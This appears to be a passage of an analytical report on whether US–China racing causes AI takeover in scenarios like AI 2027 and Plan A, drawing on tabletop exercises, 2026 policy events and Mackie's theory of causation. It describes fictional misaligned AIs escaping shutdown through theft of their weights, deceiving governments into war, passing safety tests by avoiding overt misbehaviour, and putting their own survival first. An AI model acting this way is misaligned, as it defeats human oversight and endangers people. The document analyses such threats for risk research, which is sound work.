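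Krier's more serious objection is that Plan A gives governments tools for repression. They would have monitoring equipment in the data centres on which nearly everything depends. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, consumer services that fully guarantee nobody will keep users' data could use only the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, compared with a limit of 100 billion without that guarantee. The plan also bans companies from publishing the weights of advanced models, so people couldn't avoid surveillance by running such models on their own computers.

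The AI 2040 team replies that the US government can already look inside data centres and take over companies using the Defense Production Act. This overstates the government's present power, because much of what it could demand under the Act is legally uncertain. A government is also more likely to use equipment that is already in place. The team argues more convincingly that Plan A would leave more companies and countries with advanced AI and let the public see how companies train it. That would make it harder for one person to control the only powerful system. One team member said the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private computing and without the ban on publishing weights.

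Plan A relies on private companies and national regulators, with no world regulator. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asked why the US government doesn't take over the companies when they have become so unpopular in the story. The reader argued that officials who really believed in superintelligence would be very unlikely to leave it to private companies. Aschenbrenner had made a similar prediction. Nationalizing the companies might make it easier for the US government to keep its promises to China, but it would also remove some of the competition that Plan A uses to prevent a dictatorship.

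### What varies and what doesn't

| Scenario | Rivals and lead | State's role | Decision about a doubtful model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Two American rivals one month behind; China six months behind, then briefly ahead | US government tests models, then forces a merger | President shuts Agent-4 down, but it has already escaped | Humans keep the Earth; misaligned AI gets most of space |
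| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Competing companies; the US and China as military rivals | Governments are mainly U3's targets | OpenEye keeps using U3 | AI takeover; few survivors |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Other AI developers; no important foreign rival | Very small | Galvanic deploys Sable as an ordinary product | AI takeover; human extinction |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Many companies and states; no single leader | States automate their own work | Many small decisions to replace people | People gradually lose control |
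| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The US leads China, but they agree to slow down | Governments regulate companies and inspect each other | Regulators and other countries can block it | People probably keep control |

A misaligned AI can take over without a foreign rival, and Sable's story barely involves one. A close race among companies can even help if it produces an early warning or a trustworthy alternative. But hostile states repeatedly give misaligned AI systems opportunities, either by hosting an escaped model or by having armies that an AI can set against each other.

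Competition remains in all of these scenarios. Galvanic has competitors, and companies still compete under Plan A, although they can no longer keep their research secret. Readers can therefore learn more from the scenarios about the effect of rivalry between states than about what a single developer with no competitors would do. The scenarios also assume that developers can't easily tell whether a very capable model is safe, except in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where that matters less.

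Cotra left open how much lower the risk of takeover would be without racing. Kokotajlo's estimates suggest one answer. He thinks people would more likely than not lose control under current race conditions, but gives Plan A about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Losing control isn't quite the same as total catastrophe, and besides ending the race between states, Plan A adds transparency and years of alignment research. The gap between his estimates reflects how much he expects the whole plan to help, which is more than one could expect from a truce alone.

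## Exercises and events that test the assumed race

Whoever writes a scenario decides what both sides of the race will do. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the rivals and nobody fixes the ending in advance, so the exercise gives some idea of how people in those positions might behave. It can't show whether the United States and China are really in such a race, because evidence for that has to come from what governments and companies do.

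### Forty-three games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed to explore how advanced AI might arrive. In its first full version, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team decides which AI research to fund and takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of. The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's, and a facilitator then works out the results. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on others, and each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

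*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. International agreements and challenges to them both emerged repeatedly. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

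These findings are the impressions of the game's three senior facilitators, gathered in structured interviews, not a count of how often races ended badly. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it would be surprising if the facilitators thought races were harmless. The agreements are more informative because players chose to make them while competing.

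### What officials do when China seems to be ahead

RAND runs shorter exercises for policymakers and analysts, in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president during an AI crisis. According to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run nine scenarios 52 times in total by October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, though RAND has published detailed results for only some of them.

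*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence agencies that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The players' advice depended heavily on what they believed about reaching AGI first. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

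In the terms of the 2013 race model, players with different levels of enmity chose different levels of risk after hearing the same news. The result also fits Frelinger and Mueller's argument that states race because they expect a decisive prize for coming first. But whatever they thought of the prize, players often agreed on measures that would speed up AI development, such as more investment, looser energy regulation and access to classified data for AI companies. They also wanted to check the claims about China's timetable and the American company's model, but the government had no quick way to do so.

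The players could discover that the Chinese programme was a bluff or didn't exist only if the organisers had written that into the scenario. Two Moonshots therefore assumes a Chinese race for AGI and tests how Americans might respond to it.

### Mistaking an AI for China

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, held in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

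In the first turn, every group argued about whether China was involved. If China was, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before it could spread. They couldn't do both, because a government that mobilised against China in the first week might find in the second week that it had antagonised the country whose help it needed most.

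A misaligned AI could therefore gain a lot by making its actions look like a foreign attack. In Joshua Clymer's scenario, an AI called U3 tricks the United States and China into a war, and the exercise suggests that officials wouldn't need to be especially foolish for this to happen. The experienced players considered military action against China while they were still unsure who had attacked, even though no AI adviser was misleading them. They also identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

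*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Both problems would matter even if no country were racing.

### Playing out AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has turned *AI 2027* into an exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. About a dozen people took roles such as the US president and the AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, with AI improving at the pace of the original scenario. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

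Another player compared two games that differed in which government was most worried about AI. In the first, a competent and alarmed American administration led an international agreement to pause, and humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and alarmed country, and it refused to accept either extinction or American dominance. The other players acted roughly as they expected their characters would in real life, and the AI systems won easily.

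The difference came from bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it would lose the race. China's own proposal offered little to an American government that was ahead and didn't worry much about takeover. Even Brazil was afraid to support the Chinese proposal against American wishes. Meanwhile, AI advisers used the conflicts between people to advance their own goals. The American companies missed the misalignment because they tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI avoided.

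Few other exercises come this close to changing one feature of the race and observing the result. But there were only two games, and the group that designed them also wrote the scenarios they resemble. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to use whatever influence it had. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again.

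These exercises are good at exposing disagreements and missing information, since players have to act before they know everything and then defend what they did. They provide little evidence of how likely any outcome is, because players don't risk losing a real election or war and the organisers decide how fast AI improves. A person also has to play the superintelligence. Adler notes that a real one would make better plans than his, which suggests that the AI side is too weak. But players may defer to it too readily because they know it is supposed to be superintelligent, and the player who compared the two games doubted that real AI systems would be so persuasive.

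### Is China racing for superintelligence?

A country can compete hard in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. RAND researchers describe five races between countries: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global AI market, and to manage AI's risks. Most takeover scenarios depend on the race to develop AGI. If China is mainly trying to adopt AI throughout its economy, an American company that paused to investigate an untrusted model would have less to fear from Chinese competition.

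The Chinese government's best-known AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan, promotes adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025. The plan aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it covers science, industry, consumer services, welfare and public administration. A debate published by the newsletter ChinaTalk earlier that year favoured the view that China had no Manhattan Project for AGI. Private companies did most of the development, while officials concentrated on practical uses.

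Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, makes the best-known case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and is still largely one. A race requires both countries to compete, but he finds that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many of its promoters benefit from the investment and permissive regulation it encourages. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

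The point about who benefits is a reason for suspicion, but a company can profit from a true claim. His evidence about China matters more. In mid-2025, *Against racing to AGI* also doubted that a race to AGI was under way, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. The latter paper recommends that any American project spend heavily on finding out the truth, for example by monitoring how much electricity Chinese data centres use. Belief in a race could also cause one, because China might feel compelled to join if the narrative takes hold, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

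Chinese reactions to *AI 2027* are less direct evidence. One study looked at nine Chinese-language articles, videos, posts and discussions, mostly from the first few days after the scenario came out in April 2025. Four of them left out the US–China race entirely. An article on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper gave a detailed timeline with every reference to China removed. A subtitled video of an interview with two of the scenario's authors stopped before the part about China. Less prominent writers were freer. One blogger retold the whole story, including the theft and Taiwan, under the label of science fiction, but the retelling had only 24 views two weeks later. In a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that drew about 155,000 views, many people complained that the scenario was biased against China.

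The study suggested that if Beijing came to see AGI as a security priority, it might block foreign forecasts like *AI 2027* more consistently. The forecast's website was still accessible in China, which is slight evidence that Beijing did not yet see AGI that way. The missing references are harder to interpret, because an editor who feared trouble would remove a story about Chinese spies and the fall of the Communist Party whether or not the government was racing.

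The evidence of a push for the most advanced AI comes mainly from companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips abroad that they couldn't import, and American agencies accuse several of them of copying American models on a large scale. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China already has AI with advanced hacking abilities or will develop it in slightly less than a year. But a country could reach those capabilities by following others, so they don't show that China is trying to lead.

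The Chinese state supports its AI industry without obviously directing it towards superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. On the scale of state involvement, the funding is a small step beyond being a customer, and the travel advice is a mild security rule. In *AI 2027*, China starts to merge its AI research under one company in mid-2026, but in September 2026 American agencies were still naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as separate companies.

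On this evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, but it isn't clear that their government is. A secret state programme could exist, and Chinese policy could change quickly. But an American official who assumes that Beijing is already doing everything it can to reach superintelligence first goes well beyond what is publicly known. A pause of a year or more could let Chinese companies catch up whatever their government wants, so the government's aims matter more when judging the downside of a short pause than of a long one.

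### What governments did in 2026

The table places four American actions on the scale of state involvement.

| Action in 2026 | Place on the scale | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Customer, using its buying power as a threat | Control |
| Security agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying models (8 September) | A warning, milder than a security rule | Control of what rivals can copy |
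| Commerce Department restricts remote use of AI chips (19 November) | Security rule, aimed at data centres | Restraint, but only of China |
| National Security Agency reportedly asks for a pause in cryptography research (December) | An informal attempt to share in managing one kind of research | Restraint and control |

Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk grew out of its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional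 retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The court's reasoning poses a problem for alignment. A developer that discovers a model is misaligned has to be able to change it, but a government that sees this ability as a threat might insist on a copy that the developer can't change. The dispute was about who sets the limits on military use. It shows that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without taking it over, but it isn't a clear example of a government responding to China.

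Scott Alexander sees another parallel with his scenario in a dispute over Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic released generally in June 2026, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that *AI 2027* had predicted "something like the fight over Fable", quoting his April 2025 forecast that AI good at cyberwarfare would put governments under intense pressure to step in. He expected this to hurt people who wanted a pause, because nobody would want to let China's automated hackers get ahead. He also expected it to leave AI companies in a position like that of uranium miners, without full nationalization. The comparison explains why officials might get involved with a model like Fable, but not how much control they gained over it, so it isn't enough to place the dispute on the scale.

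In the September advisory, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). The official's account, if right, supports Kokotajlo's view that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

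The November rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to this computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). A longer American lead would make a pause easier, as Aschenbrenner hoped. But the rule doesn't require American companies to use the extra time for safety, and it gives China another reason to believe that the United States wants to keep it behind.

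In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, December 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

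This was the only one of the four actions meant to slow American AI research. The agency was concerned about codes, not misalignment, but the objections were familiar. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, partly because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This argument applies even if no rival is racing, as long as one is capable of making the same discovery.

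### Rivals in real safety decisions

American politicians and executives often use China as an argument against strict regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Against racing to AGI* adds that OpenAI has opposed restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would harm America's chances against China. These statements could affect how much risk the law allows companies to take, but they are not about whether to release or keep using a particular model.

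Two changes to companies' safety policies come closer to testing the assumed race. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The provision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to *TIME*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic's executives argued that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead.

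Carlsmith described this kind of escalation, but the rivals in both cases are other AI developers in general, and most of the leading ones are American. Both changes also loosened rules for future decisions, and neither shows that fear of being overtaken led a company to deploy a model it had specific reason to distrust.

AI companies have also shown restraint. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, it gave up sales that its competitors might have taken. An outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic may have felt able to wait. It released Fable, a model of the same class, about two months later. OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted access to their cryptography findings while competing fiercely. In both cases,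 the danger was that people would misuse the AI's capabilities, which is easier to demonstrate and to explain to customers than misalignment.

*AI 2027* depends on racing leading to the deployment of an untrusted model, but this link is poorly documented. There is plenty of evidence that people bring up rivals when they argue over regulation, and some evidence that companies consider competitors when they write their safety policies. But there is no well-documented public case of fear of China leading a company or government to keep using a model that its own safety staff wanted to switch off.

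Such a case might be hard to find even if it had happened. Companies don't publish the minutes of their release meetings, and outsiders may never hear about a model that a developer uses only internally. A manager who feared losing to a competitor would also have good reasons to give a different explanation, such as customer demand or inconclusive test results, and that explanation might be partly true.

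## Whether racing is a cause, a condition or a separate dimension

Analysts who compare scenarios can record racing as a cause of the takeover, as a condition that made it more likely, or as a dimension like speed, which has a value in every scenario whatever the ending. These are mostly answers to different questions, not rival theories. Invented cases are useful for working out how racing affects a decision, because the writer can explain why a company kept using a model that its own staff doubted. Outsiders rarely learn this about real companies, but the writer's explanation shouldn't be mistaken for evidence about the world.

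### How existing schemes record it

The 2021 framework treats competitive pressure as a dimension by giving it a value for every scenario, but its phrase "cause or exacerbate" also covers causes and conditions. A value of "strong" in its comparison doesn't show whether the pressure produced the takeover or was just intense at the time.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats racing as a cause. It divides catastrophic risks by source into malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It classes the race as an environmental cause because competition pushes people to deploy unsafe systems or hand control over to them. A takeover like the one in AI 2027 belongs in two of these categories, since the race helps to explain why OpenBrain kept using Agent-4, but the disaster also required Agent-4 to go rogue. The paper accepts that its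 categories interact, and describes, for example, how a corporate race could lead a company to neglect security, so that one of its systems leaks. Anyone counting takeovers by category would still need a rule for those that belong in more than one.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected from existing frameworks, puts racing and misalignment further apart. It lists "competitive dynamics" under socioeconomic and environmental harms, and AI systems that pursue their own goals under AI system safety. A separate taxonomy of causes classifies risks by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment, but has no entry for racing. This is sensible for a catalogue, in which people need to find each risk, but it doesn't help them work out what part racing played in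 a particular scenario.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, treats competition as a dimension. Its five core scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether automated research quickly makes AI much more capable or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. This makes the scenarios easy to compare, but the number of competitors isn't the same as race intensity, because a dominant project with nervous leaders could race harder than five relaxed ones.

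### Mackie on causes

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit couldn't have burned the house down without flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough, but the others wouldn't have been enough without the short circuit. A fire could also have started in another way, such as somebody knocking over a lighted oil stove. Mackie called a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his view, this is usually what people mean by a cause.

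In the race ending of AI 2027, the set of conditions that led to takeover might include a misaligned Agent-4, inconclusive evidence against it, a Chinese rival two months behind, committee members who dread losing to China, and monitoring too weak to catch Agent-4 later. If the set wouldn't have been enough without the rival, racing was a cause. By the same reasoning, so were the misalignment and the inconclusive evidence. Mackie's account gives no reason to single out one of them as *the* cause.

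He also argued that what counts as a cause depends on what is being compared, which he called the causal field. Suppose a man who was exposed to radiation gets skin cancer. The radiation may be the cause if the question is why he has cancer now when he didn't before, but not if the question is why he got cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation didn't.

The two endings of *AI 2027* have the same rival, the same two-month gap and the same committee, and they differ because two committee members voted differently. Comparing them therefore can't show what racing contributed. Racing can appear as a cause only if the comparison includes a scenario without a race. Anyone who concludes from the two endings that the vote mattered and the race didn't has assumed that conclusion by choosing cases that both include the race.

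Mackie's definition is also a little looser than asking whether the takeover would have happened without the race. If two misaligned systems could each have taken over alone, removing either one would not have prevented a takeover, but each belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for one. In such cases, it is clearer to record the factor as redundant than to insist that it was or wasn't a cause.

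### The case for each option

The best argument for calling racing a cause is that it explains why, in many scenarios, sensible people keep using a model they have specific reasons to doubt. A rival two months behind is a better explanation than stupidity, because it gives them a reason that a careful person might accept.

The main problem with calling racing the cause is that having a rival doesn't give a developer's model bad goals. A lone developer using OpenBrain's training methods would probably get much the same Agent-4. Blaming racing therefore encourages people to think a truce would solve the problem, when developers still wouldn't know how to align their systems.

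There is an exception if haste spoiled the training, as it seems to have done when DeepCent chose a quick fix in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has a milder example. Elaris Labs keeps its models' reasoning in readable text until it falls too far behind OpenBrain, then gives this up. Its researchers still find a way to train the less readable model without the bad behaviour they had seen before.

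Racing appears in scenarios that end well as well as ones that end badly, which fits calling it a condition. The label also matches how people usually talk about risk. For example, icy roads make crashes more likely, although most people who drive on them get home. The AI Futures Project author takes roughly this view, writing that race dynamics "exacerbate the risk of AI catastrophe" by drawing computing power away from alignment.

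"Condition" is a broad term. In Mackie's example of a house fire, it covers both the oxygen and the missing sprinkler. An analyst who calls every race a condition will miss the cases where the race decided the outcome. Racing can also be a condition across a group of scenarios and a cause in one of them. For example, it can be present in ten scenarios that end well and still be the reason an eleventh ends badly.

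If analysts treat racing as a separate dimension, they can rate every scenario on it, including those with no race or no takeover. They can then look for scenarios that differ in race intensity but little else. They also don't have to decide in advance what effect racing has.

Its weakness is that race intensity gets mixed up with other variables, particularly these:

- **Lead.** A short lead might seem to mean an intense race, but in the 2013 race model a leader's safety depends on its lead divided by its enmity, so the same lead can go with very different levels of risk. In the competing-AIs scenario, OpenBrain is ahead and devotes 3% of its computing power to safety in the summer of 2027, while Elaris devotes 7% and NeuroMorph 9%. The company with the most room to be careful is the least careful.
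- **Speed.** Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more, which may frighten people into racing harder. But the brain-in-a-box scenario has extremely fast progress and needs no race at all.
- **Number of AI systems.** The author of the competing-AIs scenario thinks that a closer race among several companies has three effects. Companies become less willing to slow down, they release powerful models sooner, and the world ends up with a greater variety of models. The first makes catastrophe likelier. Early release probably helps, because it alerts the public, and the effect of variety is unclear. A coder who recorded only "several competitors" would lump all this together.

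The size of the lead is especially easy to misread because it changes in response to the decisions that analysts want to explain. In *AI 2027*, the American lead grows from two months to three in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, and disappears in the ending where it slows down. In December 2027, the longer lead therefore goes with human extinction and the lack of a lead with human survival. The committee's vote affected both the lead and the outcome, so this correlation doesn't show that long leads are deadly. The useful figure is the lead just before the vote, which was two months in both endings.

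### Removing the rival

A simple test makes the causal question more precise. Remove the rival, hold the rest of the story fixed, and ask:

1. Would the model still be misaligned?
2. If so, would people still deploy it, or keep using it?
3. If they did, would it still be able to take over?

Each question takes the earlier steps as given, so the rival disappears before training in the first, before the main decision in the second, and after deployment in the third. Removing China from the start of *AI 2027* instead would also remove the theft of Agent-2, the security clearances and much of the government's interest in AI, leaving an entirely different story. But removing the rival late can miss slow effects, such as OpenBrain's clearance rules driving out some AI safety sympathizers months before the vote.

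Separating the steps matters because their effects multiply. Suppose that in a race there is a 60% chance that the model is misaligned, a 70% chance that people would deploy a misaligned model, and an 80% chance that it would then take over, for an overall risk of about 34%. If the chances without a rival are 50%, 30% and 60%, the risk is 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a race could nearly quadruple the risk while only slightly raising the chance of misalignment.

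The table applies the test to seven takeover cases or near misses, and to Plan A, where the race mostly stops. The two sides of each *AI 2027* ending have separate rows because the race affects them differently. The answers are judgements about what would have happened in the stories, and some are debatable.

| Case | Rival to remove | Still misaligned? | Still deployed? | Still able to take over? | Role of racing |
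|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Any competitor | Yes | Yes, or it escapes | Yes | A condition at most |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | All competitors | Yes | Probably, but less widely | Less likely, because people would hand over less | Probable cause, through deployment |
| AI 2027 race ending, US side | China | Probably | Probably not, after the safety team's warning | Probably, but more slowly | Probable cause, through deployment |
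| AI 2027 race ending, Chinese side | United States | Probably | Probably not | Unclear | Probable cause of China's deployment, but redundant for the takeover |
| AI 2027 slowdown ending, US side | China | No; Safer-4 is aligned either way | Yes, after more testing | No takeover to explain | A condition, in a near miss |
| AI 2027 slowdown ending, Chinese side | United States | Perhaps not | Probably not | Unclear | Probable cause of China's loss of control, without a worldwide takeover |
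| Competing AIs | China | Yes | Yes, because American rivals remain | Much less able | Probable cause, through Agent-4's escape |
| Plan A | China | Unknown | No; regulators block it | No takeover to explain | Low after the deal; useful mainly as a dimension |

In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, companies, schools and ministries all fear falling behind, but no particular country is the rival. Rivalry between states is only one possible source of that fear, so the scenario supports a claim about competition in general and a much weaker one about geopolitics.

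The most important row for *AI 2027* is the American one for the race ending, and its "probably not" is only a reasonable guess. The main argument for continuing is the threat from DeepCent, and two changed votes would be enough to stop. But the committee might have continued without any rival if the inconclusive evidence and the leaders' wish to keep their power were strong enough reasons on their own.

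In the race ending, the General Secretary's offer of a pause is good evidence that he would have stopped if the Americans weren't ahead of him. So racing caused a terrible decision in Beijing, but the takeover would probably have happened anyway, because Agent-5 was already well on its way to controlling the United States and may not have needed the Chinese model's help.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain hurriedly deploys Safer-4, which is much the same gamble that the committee took with Agent-4 in the race ending. The main difference is that Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. An analyst who studied only takeovers would miss this decision and might overestimate how reliably racing leads to disaster.

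The competing-AIs scenario is an exception to the usual pattern. OpenBrain would have deployed Agent-4 even without China, because two American companies were close behind, and the President shuts the model down despite the race. China matters later because it gives Agent-4 a better way to escape. If Agent-4 smuggled out its own weights, it would have little computing power, no alibi if caught, and no powerful allies. Letting Chinese hackers steal it solves all three problems.

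China also soon stops using Agent-4, because its own model is nearly as capable. Both superpowers therefore give up a suspect model during a race when they have a decent replacement. The countries that go on to use Agent-4 have no comparable model of their own, and many fear permanent dependence on the United States. Race intensity may be highest among these countries, even though they have no chance of winning.

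Plan A comes closest to a world without a race, but it doesn't isolate the effect of racing. China and the competing companies still exist. The deal also adds years of slower development and changes how developers build AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would no longer have a reason to rush towards models whose reasoning people can't read. If Plan A went well, nobody could tell how much was due to the truce and how much to the extra years.

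### Where two coders would disagree

Two analysts who fill in the table separately will soon disagree about which rivals to remove. OpenBrain wants to win what AI 2027 calls "twin arms races", against China and against its American competitors. An analyst who removes only China leaves the company in a race, while one who removes every rival can't tell which mattered. Analysts can solve this by running the test twice, first without the foreign state and then without any competitors. If the answer changes only in the second test, the scenario supports a claim about competition but not about geopolitics.

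Coders will also disagree about whether haste made Agent-4 misaligned. One could argue that it did, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain produces an aligned model by January 2028, about three months after deciding to slow down, and might have taken those months earlier without a rival. Another could reply that nobody mentions China when OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3 in April 2027. The team is complacent, and the company expects critics to prove that something is wrong. Both arguments are reasonable, so the coders need a strict rule. They should record racing as a cause of misalignment only if a developer knowingly passes up a safer method because of a rival. DeepCent comes close enough to qualify, because it knows what OpenBrain did and rejects a similar pause for fear of falling behind. OpenBrain doesn't qualify, so its entry should be "not shown", which is weaker than "no".

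Coders may also mistake a desire to win for fear of losing. In the race ending, when China offers a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Both sides are still developing AI as fast as they can, but race intensity means fear of a rival, and these leaders sound greedy or triumphant. A coder should therefore judge race intensity by the reasons the characters give, and record ambition separately. The distinction matters because a longer lead or a treaty might calm people who are afraid, but might do nothing for people who just want to win.

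A related dispute is over whose beliefs about the race count. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement argued that most politicians see AI and China as completely separate issues, and connect them only if they already accept that there is a race to superintelligence. If so, a rival two months behind could have no effect on a president who never thinks about the gap. Coders should therefore record decision-makers' beliefs and the actual gap in separate columns, and note who supplied the beliefs. For example, Agent-5, a misaligned AI, adds to American commanders' genuine fear by warning them about terrifying Chinese weapons.

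### Recording the state separately

It is tempting to treat state involvement as a sign of racing, since governments often step in because they fear a rival. But a government can also step in to stop a race. A coder therefore needs to record how far the state is involved, using the scale that runs from no role to ownership, and what its involvement does:

- **Speeding:** the state helps a project go faster or accept more risk.
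- **Restraining:** the state delays or stops a project, or makes it accept more checks.
- **Captured:** officials still give the orders, but AI systems largely determine what they order.

The table gives these alongside race intensity, which is scored from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means that rivals play no part in the decision, 1 that a rival is a minor consideration, 2 that it is one of several important reasons to hurry, and 3 that it is the main reason. The score measures the pressure on decision-makers, whether or not they give in to it. If it depended on what they decided, analysts couldn't use it to test whether the pressure affected their decisions.

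| Case | Race intensity | Level of state involvement | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | 0 or 1 | None needed | None |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 2 | User of AI | Slowly captured |
| AI 2027 race ending, US side | 3 | Shares in management | Speeding, then captured |
| AI 2027 race ending, Chinese side | Probably 3 | Merged national project | Speeding, then captured |
| AI 2027 slowdown ending, US side | 3 | Shares in management, then forces a merger | Restraining, then speeding |
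| AI 2027 slowdown ending, Chinese side | 3 | Merged national project | Speeding, then captured |
| Competing AIs, US side | 3 | Tests models, then forces a merger | Restraining, then speeding |
| Plan A | 3 before the deal, 1 after | Security rules and limits on capability | Restraining |

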